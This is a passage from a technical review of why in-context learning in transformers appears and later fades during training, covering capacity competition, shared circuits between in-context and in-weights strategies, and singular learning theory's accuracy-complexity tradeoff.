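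The theorem implies that the network will reach rank 1 if training continues long enough, even when the true matrix has a higher rank. A solution with the right rank can therefore be transient too. However, the network would no longer fit its data once it reached rank 1, whereas the training loss keeps falling when transformers lose in-context learning (ICL).

### Late changes in transformers

Most attempts to apply these ideas to transformers concern grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites evidence that the features in a transformer's kernel come to match the trigonometric functions useful for modular arithmetic, and that this match changes as the network groks. This supports the idea that the network moves from fixed to learned features. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes related work that bounds the delay before generalization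 using a ratio of weight norms and the rate at which the weights contract, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. But in the paper's own experiment, which controlled for weight norm, a change in the network's internal representations was a closer precursor of generalization than a change in norm.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes a late collapse, already reported in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), that resembles misgrokking. This collapse happened without weight decay, so the theorem behind the misgrokking result cannot explain it. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse in transformers and measured how it depends on weight decay. But it disagrees with the other two papers about how the weight matrices change during the collapse, and the collapses may be different failures.

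No one appears to have shown that any of these theorems applies to the disappearance of ICL in a transformer, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the kernel regime, the early solution uses features that barely change from their initial values. But a transformer typically has to build an induction circuit before it can learn in context, so its features have already changed a great deal by the time ICL appears. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression also doesn't switch between regimes, because its features never change.

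Weight decay also explains the main ICL result poorly. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the switching time goes to infinity as weight decay goes to zero, but Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade without any penalty and last longer with one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a late bias is probably important if changing the decay moves the transition but leaves the final accuracy the same. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 runs, the penalty changed which solution the network used when training stopped. Nguyen and Reddy made ICL fade faster by applying weight decay to attention, which fits a late bias better, but they explained it without a kernel regime.

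Margin growth would not require a penalty, and it could occur in the image task because that task uses cross-entropy. But Singh and colleagues concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than in-weights learning. If so, a late bias toward the largest margin for a given weight norm should preserve ICL. This argument is not decisive, because they trained with Adam, which the margin theorems do not cover, and the comparison left out context-constrained in-weights learning.

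Drift among equally good solutions cannot explain the switch in the regression task, because the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss. This is true even though the targets contain fresh noise, as in the work of Blanc and colleagues. One-way jumps are not a general explanation either. In one of the 2025 runs on handwritten characters, ICL faded and later came back, which could not happen if the network had entered a region it could never leave.

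## Competition for limited capacity

A network with enough capacity could learn a new solution and still keep the old one, but fading is often explained by competition between the two. "Competition" can mean three different things, which lead to different predictions about larger networks.

Solutions can compete for a network's limited capacity. For each position in its input, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds its results to. The number of entries in this vector is the network's *width*. If the network has too few weights or too small a width to hold both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), memorizing more associations will damage ICL.

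Solutions can also compete to reduce the same remaining error, as in explaining away. This slows a solution's development without damaging it, and it can happen regardless of the network's capacity.

Finally, solutions can compete for control of the output, as the two predictors do in the gated model of *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. The losing solution can remain intact.

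Only competition for space is a claim about capacity. It predicts that both solutions will survive in a large enough network.

Limited space can preserve ICL by preventing the network from memorizing, or destroy it because memorizing uses up the space. Suppose a network has a width of 64 and ICL needs 20 dimensions. If memorizing the data needs 80 dimensions, the network can't do it, and ICL stays. If memorizing needs 50, it fits only by displacing ICL. If it needs 40, both fit. In this example, ICL should fade only when memorizing needs between 44 and 64 dimensions. But Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade at a width of 64 with both 1,600 and 12,800 characters. If the space needed for memorizing grows even roughly in proportion to the number of characters, both cases are unlikely to fall within such a narrow range.

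A more realistic version of the claim lets features overlap. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.125 at a width of 64 and about 0.06 at 256. If 50 other features of equal strength are active, their combined interference is about $\sqrt{50/d}$ of the signal, or 88% at a width of 64 and 44% at 256, so extra width would reduce the competition gradually.

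### Wider networks in the 2023 experiments

Singh and colleagues tested this in 2023 by changing the width of their transformer. In wider networks, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually, as expected if competition for the residual stream causes the decline. Adding layers, which adds weights without widening the stream, did not slow the decline. If limited capacity was the cause, the limit was therefore more likely the width of the stream than the total number of weights.

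Singh and colleagues tested whether ICL had lasted longer in wider networks simply because those networks were better at it. They trained networks of different widths on data that only ICL or only IWL could solve, in the same form as their tests for each strategy. Greater width improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL. They inferred that ICL had lasted longer in the wider networks of the original runs because it competed less with IWL. They presented this as initial evidence, again from only two random seeds per setting.

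Wider networks also tend to learn in fewer steps, which could affect the comparison. If extra width only sped up memorization, ICL should have faded sooner. It faded more slowly, so faster memorization can't explain the result, and this supports the inference.

However, the control may have missed a way that a wider residual stream helps ICL. Networks trained on the ICL-only data had to choose between two labels, while those in the main experiment had to copy one of 1,600 or more. Distinguishing that many labels could require a wider residual stream even if the network memorizes nothing. Better ICL would also leave less error for memorization to reduce. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, where the two strategies share no weights, raising the strength of the attention term from 3 to 5 makes the gradient for memorization about seven times smaller. Higher peaks and slower declines could therefore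 result from competition for the remaining error alone.

Widening the stream also enlarges the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the stream's width. The shortage might involve a particular component, as in the 2025 two-layer network, where ICL and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) compete for the first-layer attention heads. Competition for space can't explain by itself why IWL wins, so Singh and colleagues had to assume that training favors IWL in the long run.

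### A shifting mixture of algorithms

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, describe fading as a gradual change in the mixture of algorithms that produces the output. Like Gibson and colleagues, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with 10 states. They compared its predictions with those of four algorithms, which differ in two respects:

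- *Unigram* algorithms use how often each state appears in the context, while *bigram* algorithms use how often each state follows another.
- *Inference* algorithms estimate the next state from the context alone, while *retrieval* algorithms use the context to choose among stored training chains.

Bigram inference is the generalizing predictor for this task. It estimates the probability that state $j$ follows state $i$ as

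$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{1+n_{ij}}{k+n_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ in the context, $n_i$ is the number of times $i$ has appeared, and $k$ is the number of states. If $i$ has appeared 40 times and $j$ has followed it 12 times, the estimate is 13/50, or 0.26. Bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor. It averages the training chains' predictions, weighting each chain by how probable it makes the observed transitions.

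Park and colleagues then fitted the transformer's predictions as a weighted average of all four:

$$p_{\text{model}} \approx \sum_a w_a\,p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

The fit was almost perfect. With 64 training chains, unigram inference dominated first, then bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps, the weight slowly shifted to bigram retrieval, which has a lower loss on the training chains.

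The weights, fitted using only training chains, also predicted how the transformer's error on new chains would fall and then rise. For example, suppose the true probability of a transition in a new chain is 0.26. Bigram inference estimates it correctly, but retrieval gives 0.10 because no training chain matches. As the weight on inference falls from 90% to 30%, the combined estimate drops from 0.244 to 0.148. The same shift toward retrieval improves predictions on training chains, so the training loss keeps falling.

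This explains the test scores well but doesn't identify what the algorithms compete for. The weights have to add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. A falling weight for bigram inference doesn't mean its mechanism has degraded, and a single mechanism halfway between two algorithms would appear as an equal mixture of them. In the later retrieval phase, Park and colleagues found some MLP neurons that encoded transition probabilities from the training chains, but they found none during the bigram inference phase. This suggests that the network stored more about the training chains as bigram inference lost influence, though not that the new information took capacity from bigram inference.

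They also found that a wider network can make the general solution harder to obtain. When they increased the width from 64 to 256, bigram inference appeared only with 16 times as many training chains, about 1,024. They saw no reason why a wider network could not implement bigram inference, so they concluded that retrieval had become relatively faster to learn. This fits the race condition's prediction for larger networks, but a larger capacity to memorize would also raise the number of chains needed.

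The result seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that width helps ICL, but the two papers compared networks differently. Singh and colleagues compared them over the same number of training steps. Park and colleagues gave each network the same amount of computation, which they estimated from the number of weights and the amount of data processed. Quadrupling the width gives the layers about 16 times as many weights, so the wider network gets about a sixteenth as many steps. When Park and colleagues had trained every network for 10,000 steps, larger networks seemed better at generalizing. They rejected that result because larger networks learn more per step, and the advantage disappeared at equal computation.

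Neither comparison establishes whether a larger network would eventually keep both solutions, because neither paper trained every network until its solution stopped changing.

### Networks with enough room

Some networks generalize first even though they have enough capacity to memorize everything. Nguyen and Reddy found this in their one-layer transformer, so limited capacity did not cause in-context learning (ICL) to appear there.

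The evidence against limited capacity as the cause of ICL's later fading is less direct. As ICL faded in that transformer, the ICL and IWL losses kept the relation predicted for independent strategies. Strong interference between the strategies should have disturbed that relation. Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that capacity could still matter in other networks.

More direct evidence comes from a network that lost an ability under ordinary training but kept it, at the same size, when trained differently. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) examines *structural ICL*, the ability to use context even when a word's embedding (the vector that represents it) carries no learned information. The researchers tested for this ability by replacing words with random vectors. A model that fails this test can still learn in context from familiar words, an ability they call *conditional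 ICL*.

Their main task requires a small transformer to work out whether a word is a noun or an adjective. For example, after "dog is happy", the correct output is "happy dog dog" if the query is "dog" and "happy happy happy" if the query is "happy". Word order varies, but the model can always infer each word's role from the context. It can also memorize the roles, but 10% of the words can be either, so memory alone is right at most 95% of the time. Without these ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged.

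Under ordinary training, accuracy on random vectors rose early and then fell to zero, whether word frequencies were uniform or skewed. Conditional in-context learning (ICL) persisted except when the distribution was highly skewed. Increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect on the disappearance of structural ICL.

Anand and colleagues then replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 steps, a method called *active forgetting*. The model could no longer accumulate information about individual words in its embeddings, so it had to rely on context. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on random vectors it had never seen, but lost the benefit of memorizing common words.

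To keep both abilities, they stopped the resets partway through training, a method they call *temporary forgetting*. The model then memorized common words and continued to use context for rare and unfamiliar ones. They tuned the stopping point for each distribution, and stopping too early preserved structural ICL only sometimes. The two strategies did coexist in a single model, which Singh and colleagues had listed as an open problem in 2023.

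The model had only 64 dimensions, the smallest size Anand and colleagues found that could solve the task almost perfectly. It therefore had enough capacity for both strategies, so a lack of capacity does not explain why ordinary training lost structural ICL. Their analysis of the embeddings suggests another cause. During ordinary training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random starting vectors. The later layers then received only clustered embeddings and may have stopped working on any others. After temporary forgetting, the embeddings of rare words stayed close to random vectors, so the model continued to train on such inputs.

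This limits what the experiment can show about the handwritten characters, where ICL faded even on characters the network had seen throughout training. Unfamiliar inputs therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Resetting embeddings also removes stored information without changing the network's capacity. The experiment shows that accumulating this information contributes to the loss of structural ICL, but the cause could be the changing inputs or competition for the remaining error.

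This ability also fades in language models trained on ordinary text. Anand and colleagues examined MultiBERTs, a set of BERT language models trained from different random starting weights, at successive points in training. They trained a simple classifier to identify nouns and adjectives from the models' internal vectors. On sentences containing random vectors, the classifier's accuracy peaked early in the models' training and then fell to chance. Pythia-1.4B, a text-generating model, showed a similar pattern on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are...". When X was an untrained vector, its accuracy rose early and later fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect.

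A language model can also gain structural ICL without becoming larger. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after every step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an untrained vector rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on untrained vectors well below chance. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain GPT-2's original failure on this task, although results from a single syllogism format are little evidence about whether larger models have to give up other abilities.

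## Cooperation and competition between strategies that share parts

Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model puts in-context learning (ICL) and memorization in separate parts of the network, so each can only slow the other down. In a 2025 study of a two-layer transformer, Singh and colleagues found that ICL and the strategy that replaces it share a part of the network, and that this sharing helps ICL appear at all. They call this *coopetition*, a term from game theory for competitors who also cooperate.

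### The network and its tests

The transformer has eight heads in each attention layer, a width of 64 and no MLP layers. One of the two image-label pairs in the context always shows the query's character, usually in a different drawing. Singh and colleagues made 12,800 characters, with 20 drawings of each, by flipping and rotating the Omniglot originals.

They used four tests. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24, Y has 37 and Z has 41.

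| Test | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X with 0, Y with 1 | X | 0, from the context |
| In-weights learning (IWL) | Y with 37, Z with 41 | X | 24, from memory alone |
| Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) | Y with 24, Z with 41 | X | 24, from memory, with the label in view |
| Flip | X with 37, Y with 24 | X | 37 if ICL is in control, 24 if CIWL is |

On every test except IWL, the score compares only the two labels in the context, so guessing is right half the time. A Flip score of 1 means ICL controls the output, and 0 means CIWL does. A score of one half is ambiguous because it could come from an untrained network or from one in which the two strategies are balanced, so the Flip score has to be read alongside the other scores.

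In the standard run, the Flip score rose toward 1 before falling to 0. Other random seeds changed the timing but not the order. When Singh and colleagues trained the network 16 times as long, it still relied on CIWL. Its accuracy on the pure IWL test was 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing.

### How CIWL finds its label

An induction circuit finds a label using the image that precedes it in the context, but CIWL does not use that image. If X always had label 24 in training, the second-layer heads attend from X to 24 wherever 24 appears in the context, even next to an image of Y, and copy it to the output. Researchers call this pattern a *skip-trigram* because it links three items across gaps: 24, then later X, then 24 as the answer. If 24 is missing from the context, the heads have nothing to copy, so the network fails the pure IWL test.

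Singh and colleagues checked the copying step by switching off all but one second-layer head and setting its attention by hand. The more attention they gave the correct label, the more often the network predicted it.

The heads have to store 12,800 associations in very little space, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the associations overlap across heads. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the network worse when the other heads were active. This might explain why the heads never put more than about 80% of their attention on the correct label, although Singh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

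A one-layer transformer learned CIWL as well as the two-layer one did, but never learned ICL. Yet CIWL in the two-layer network depends heavily on the first layer. An attention head computes a *key* for each position, which determines how much attention that position attracts, and a *value*, which is what the head copies from it. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut the CIWL score from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values cut it to 59.3%. The score fell only to 95.4% without the first layer's contribution to the vector that the head computes for the query image and compares with the keys. The first layer therefore mainly prepares the labels for the second layer to find and copy. An induction circuit uses its first layer in the same way, which led Singh and colleagues to ask whether the two strategies shared a second layer.

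### Locating the switch

The researchers combined layers from different points in the same training run. Checkpoints saved after the initial plateau kept their original behavior when their second layer and output weights were replaced with those from the end of training. Networks with a first layer from the in-context learning (ICL) period therefore used ICL, even though their second layer came from a network that no longer did.

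In the reverse experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the first layer and the input embedding from one point in training and combined them with second layers from later and later points. Scores on all the tests stayed almost flat, which matches the earlier result. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore happens in the first layer, and what the second layer learns in the meantime hardly matters.

Singh and colleagues believe that once the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the image before it, they convert each label into a typical representation of its character, though they could not verify this directly. If they are right, then throughout training the second layer compares the query with an image-like vector stored at each label and copies the label that matches best. That vector comes from the drawing in the context in ICL and from the network's weights in CIWL.

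The second-layer induction heads remain after the network switches away from ICL, so finding an induction head in a trained network is not enough to show that the network is using ICL.

### Transplanting the second layer

Sharing could also help ICL to develop. Singh and colleagues first trained the network on data that only ICL can solve, by assigning new labels to the characters in every sequence. The network stalled, even though this removed the competing strategy. Singh and colleagues note in their conference slides that its loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. On the ordinary data, where memory also works, ICL had emerged within a few million sequences.

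They then repeated the training on ICL-only data, but fixed the second-layer and output weights at their values from the end of the ordinary run. The network now learned ICL quickly. The fixed weights had supported CIWL, and they supported ICL just as well once a new first layer could form.

The ordinary run had passed through a period of ICL, so its final second layer might still have been adapted to ICL. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on sequences in which the correct label was in the context but the query's character was not, so that CIWL worked and ICL did not. They saved versions of this network at many points and transplanted the second layer of each into networks training on ICL-only data. Only second layers saved between about 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training enabled ICL.

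The failures show that not just any trained weights would have helped. Early in the CIWL-only run, the second layer had presumably not yet learned to find and copy labels. Singh and colleagues think the weights from late in the run had become too specialized for CIWL, which nothing in that data discouraged.

A further experiment continued training whole networks from the CIWL-only run on the ordinary data. Networks taken early acquired ICL and then lost it, as in the standard run, while those taken late kept using CIWL and never acquired ICL. ICL thus benefits from a partly built CIWL circuit but cannot emerge alongside a finished one. CIWL does not need ICL, since it developed on nearly the same schedule with ICL blocked.

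From these experiments, Singh and colleagues derive three conditions for a strategy to appear and then fade. The strategy has to reduce the loss on the training data, lie close to the path by which the network learns the lasting strategy, and develop before the lasting strategy is complete. The last condition may explain why ICL did not appear in their runs with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, where memorizing is easier. With 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each, ICL rose and fell only slightly.

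### The toy loss

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a small mathematical model. Gradient descent adjusts four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which has a fixed target marked with a star. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2,$$

with

$$L_1 = \lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2, \qquad L_2 = \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2.$$

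The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the array of all products of the vectors' entries. $L_1$ is the error of ICL, and $L_2$ is the error of CIWL. Both errors depend on the vectors $b$ and $c$, which represent the shared second layer. The vector $a$ represents the first layer in its ICL role, and $d$ represents it in its CIWL role.

- *The products of vectors* make each part nearly useless without the others. The pull on $a$ toward its target is proportional to how well $b$ and $c$ already match theirs. In 20 dimensions, random starting vectors typically overlap with their targets by only about 0.22, so at the start the pull is about $0.22^2$, or 5%, of its full strength. This produces the initial plateau. It also makes the strategies cooperate, because whatever either one teaches $b$ and $c$ strengthens the pull on both $a$ and $d$.
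- *The product of $L_1$ and $L_2$* means that one good strategy is enough to make the loss small. It also means that the gradient from $L_2$ carries the factor $L_1+\mu$, so $d$ learns slowly once ICL works, much as in explaining away.
- *The offset $\mu$* makes CIWL the better strategy in the end. If CIWL is perfect and $a$ is zero, the loss is zero. If ICL is perfect and $d$ is zero, the loss is still $\mu L_2$.
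- *The term with $\alpha$* penalizes the network for having both $a$ and $d$. It represents the pressure on the first layer to take one role or the other.
- *The sizes* of the vectors set the speeds. Singh and colleagues gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ 20 entries each and $d$ 160. They scaled each term by the size of its arrays, so an entry of $d$ gets roughly an eighth of the gradient that an entry of $a$ gets, other things being equal.

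In the simulation, $\mu$ and $\alpha$ were both 0.1. After a plateau, $L_1$ dropped quickly, and ICL was nearly complete after about 5,000 steps. By then $b$ and $c$ were in place, and only $d$ was still far from its final value. As $d$ slowly grew, the penalty pushed $a$ back to zero and $L_1$ rose again.

A reduced version shows why $a$ gives way. Hold $b$ and $c$ at their targets, let $x$ be the fraction of $a^*$ that the network has learned and $y$ the fraction of $d^*$, and scale the errors so that an unlearned strategy has an error of 1. The loss is then

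$$\big((1-x)^2 + 0.1\big)(1-y)^2 + 0.1\,x^2y^2.$$

| ICL learned ($x$) | CIWL learned ($y$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.040 |
| 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss falls all the way from pure ICL to pure CIWL, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. Keeping both strategies complete would give a loss of 0.1, the same as ICL alone.

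With $\mu = 0$, ICL alone brings the loss to zero. $L_2$ then no longer affects $d$, leaving only the penalty, which shrinks $d$ to zero. Singh and colleagues ran 12 simulations with this setting, and ICL took over and did not fade. In 12 simulations with $\mu = 0.1$, ICL generally rose and fell, although some runs never left the plateau.

### What the toy loss assumes

The fading in these simulations is weak evidence about the transformer, because Singh and colleagues built the causes of fading into the model. They chose $\mu$ to make CIWL eventually better, $\alpha$ to make the strategies incompatible, and $d$ to make CIWL slow. The model does not explain why the transformer has these properties.

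In a summary for general readers, Singh and colleagues write that CIWL crowds out ICL through competition for capacity. But a shortage of first-layer heads seems an incomplete explanation. The first layer has eight heads, some of which could in principle have kept attending to the previous position. CIWL also needs only one layer, so it could have used the second without taking over the first.

The toy loss does not strictly force a choice between the strategies either. Halving $a$ and $d$ while doubling $b$ leaves $L_1$ and $L_2$ unchanged but cuts the penalty to a sixteenth. Repeating this step could bring the loss as close to zero as we like with both strategies intact. The simulations ended elsewhere because of the path gradient descent took, not because of where the loss is lowest.

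In the model, CIWL got slightly worse when ICL was nearly complete, then resumed improving. Singh and colleagues had not designed the model to do this. When they went back to the transformer's loss on the CIWL test, they found a similar bump. They do not fully understand it, but suspect that the emergence of ICL briefly sets back the partly formed CIWL.

Setting $\mu$ to zero also led to the experiment with exact copies of the query image, in which ICL persisted. But unlike Nguyen and Reddy's model, the toy loss gives no numerical predictions about the transformer.

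### Shared and independent parts

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, ICL appears soonest on data that the network cannot memorize. But in the 2025 network, ICL stalled on such data and appeared quickly when the network could also memorize, which could not happen if the two strategies used independent parts.

Both models may accurately describe their own networks. In the 2024 task, an MLP can recall the query's label without using the context, but CIWL has to find a label in the context and copy it, which is also most of what ICL has to do. Having two attention layers is not enough for strategies to share parts. In the attention-only model that Musat and colleagues analyzed, ICL and IWL develop along separate directions in the weights, three for ICL and one for IWL, and the memorized answer does not have to appear in the context. The contrast suggests that strategies share parts when the memorizing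 one also relies on the context, although no experiment has varied this directly.

The 2025 result also depends on details of the network. In two-layer attention-only transformers, ICL appeared when the network learned its own representation of positions but not with either of two common fixed schemes, perhaps because they make it harder to attend to the previous position. Adding MLP layers left the main result similar, but led to much more pure IWL when the data had few characters and few drawings.

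Wurgaft and colleagues object that accounts based on induction heads cannot explain fading in general, since their urn network never formed any. This objection doesn't challenge the account of the two-layer network, but it limits how far that account applies. No one seems to have independently replicated the transplant experiments either.

Later work supports the idea that the relation between the context and the query affects which strategies survive. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples, and tracks ICL, IWL and plain copying of labels from the context. Contexts that mixed similar and dissimilar examples best preserved both ICL and IWL, while copying declined. If the context always contains a near-identical example to copy from, training puts little pressure on the network to develop other strategies.

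### Heads that change roles in language models

Attention heads in language models also change roles during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function vector* heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function vector head encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding this output to the model's computation can make the model perform the task even when the examples' answers are shuffled.

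In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction may be a stepping stone that some heads lose once they have learned the more effective mechanism. This fits the one-way change but not the function vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. The second is that a function vector head may combine induction with something else, so that its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. Evidence against the second is that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still seriously damaged ICL. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the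 stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training.

The stepping-stone idea resembles coopetition because in both, one mechanism provides parts for another. But the Pythia models changed how they learned in context without losing the ability, and their accuracy on tasks specified by examples kept improving throughout. By contrast, the 2025 transformer lost in-context learning because the input from the first layer to the second-layer induction heads changed, while the heads themselves kept doing the same job.

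*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports reversals in much larger models. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models with public training data, on prompts similar to the Flip evaluator. The examples in a prompt might label favorable film reviews "negative" and unfavorable ones "positive". The model then labels a new review, following either the examples or its stored associations.

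The models repeatedly switched between relying on stored associations and following the examples. On some datasets, smaller models consistently relied on stored associations where larger ones often followed the examples. The switches could be abrupt. In a related test, the answers to a series of arithmetic questions happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last question broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of these last questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

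Measurement noise does not explain these swings. Accuracy on the same kinds of task with normal labels was stable, and one further training step barely changed the model's answers. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them. A model also does not switch entirely from one strategy to another. Scores on two datasets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across saved versions, so a model could follow the examples on one and rely on its memory for the other.

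Wen and colleagues attribute the switching to circuits competing for limited capacity, and argue that which circuits win depends on the data in each stretch of training. In a preliminary test, they continued training the large OLMo3 model on text selected either to encourage pattern-matching on the arithmetic test or to discourage it. The model settled into the intended behavior in both cases, but kept switching when trained on randomly chosen text. This supports their claim about the data, but they did not identify the circuits or measure how much capacity each one uses.

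Shared parts could also explain the speed of these reversals. In the two-layer transformer, replacing the first layer was enough to restore ICL because the second layer could still support it. If strategies in large models share parts in a similar way, a small change in an earlier layer could restore a strategy without the model having to relearn it. One way to test this would be to transplant layers between neighboring versions of OLMo3.

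## Accuracy against complexity in singular learning theory

In the two-layer transformer studied in 2025, one solution displaced another because of how their circuits were built. Carroll and colleagues offer a more general explanation of transient solutions that doesn't require knowledge of the circuits. In Bayesian statistics, a simple, less accurate solution can be the better choice when data are scarce, while a complex, more accurate one can be better when data are plentiful. If training works in a similar way, this tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity explains why a transient solution appears and then fades.

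The mathematics comes from *singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are such models. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The classical formulas for penalizing complexity assume a single best setting, so they don't apply to these networks.

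### The volume of near-optimal weights

A Bayesian *posterior* is a probability distribution over parameter settings, given the data. The posterior probability of a region $U$ is proportional to $Z_n(U)$, the region's total weight from the earlier comparison of solutions. The region's *free energy* is $-\log Z_n(U)$, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability.

The earlier example of this calculation compared two regions whose sizes stayed in a ratio of ten to one, but a region's effective size shrinks as data accumulate. A setting whose loss is $1/n$ above the lowest in its region gets 37% as much weight as the best setting, and one whose loss is $5/n$ above it gets less than 1%. Only settings within a few multiples of $1/n$ of the lowest loss contribute much, and this range narrows as $n$ grows.

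The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how quickly the volume of acceptable settings disappears as the tolerance tightens. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the LLC as

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the weight decay strength in earlier sections.) The LLC is the number of extra bits of precision needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved.

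*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two examples. If a model has one weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this length by 0.707, so specifying a setting that accurate takes half a bit more, and the LLC is 1/2. If a model has two weights and the loss is $a^2b^2$, the loss is lowest wherever either weight is zero. The settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a thin cross along the two axes, and its area also shrinks roughly as $\sqrt\epsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The LLC is therefore still 1/2, although there are two weights. It would be 1 if the loss were $a^2+b^2$, which is lowest only when both weights are zero.

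In general, a model whose loss fixes all $d$ of its weights in this way has an LLC of $d/2$, and flat directions lower that number. The LLC can therefore be read as half the number of effective parameters. It depends on the geometry of the loss around a solution's weights, which can differ even between solutions that make the same predictions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) shows this for Turing machines.

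The volume $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, so at a tolerance of $1/n$ it is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying this by $e^{-nL}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula,

$$F_n \approx n L_n + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L_n$ is the solution's average loss on the $n$ examples. The loss here has to be a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including constants that depend on which weights seemed plausible before training.

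### The switching condition

Suppose the simple solution has a loss that is higher by $\Delta L$, and the complex solution has an LLC that is higher by $\Delta\lambda$. The free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

$$n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \log n.$$

The posterior favors the simple solution while this is negative, which means while

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

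The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty for complexity only as $\log n$, so the complex solution eventually wins, however small its advantage in loss. With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 50, the switch comes when $n/\log n$ reaches 5,000, at about 54,500 samples. Other gaps give other switching points:

| Loss gap | LLC gap | Samples at the switch |
|---|---|---|
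| 0.01 | 50 | 54,500 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 117,000 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 248,000 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 671,000 |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. In the first row, the simple solution is about $e^{41}$ times as probable as the complex one at 50,000 samples. The two are equally probable at 54,500 samples, and about 500 samples later the complex solution is a hundred times as probable as the simple one.

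The omitted terms can move the switching point. If they added 100 to the free energy of the complex solution in the first row, the switch would come at about 65,500 samples instead of 54,500. Carroll and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between the two solutions but acknowledge that the assumption may fail, particularly when $n$ is small.

### Loss and complexity in transient ridge

The formula suggests what should happen in the regression task as the number of training tasks grows. A longer list of tasks should take more effective parameters to store, so the LLC of the memorizing solution should rise. Ridge regression doesn't use the list, so its LLC should stay the same. Meanwhile, the gap in loss between the two shrinks. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three kinds of training run:

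- With few tasks, the memorizing solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the network should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, memorizing has a lower loss but a higher LLC. The network should approach ridge first and turn to memorizing later, and the turn should come later when there are more tasks.
- With many tasks, memorizing has a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC, so the network should still be at ridge when training stops.

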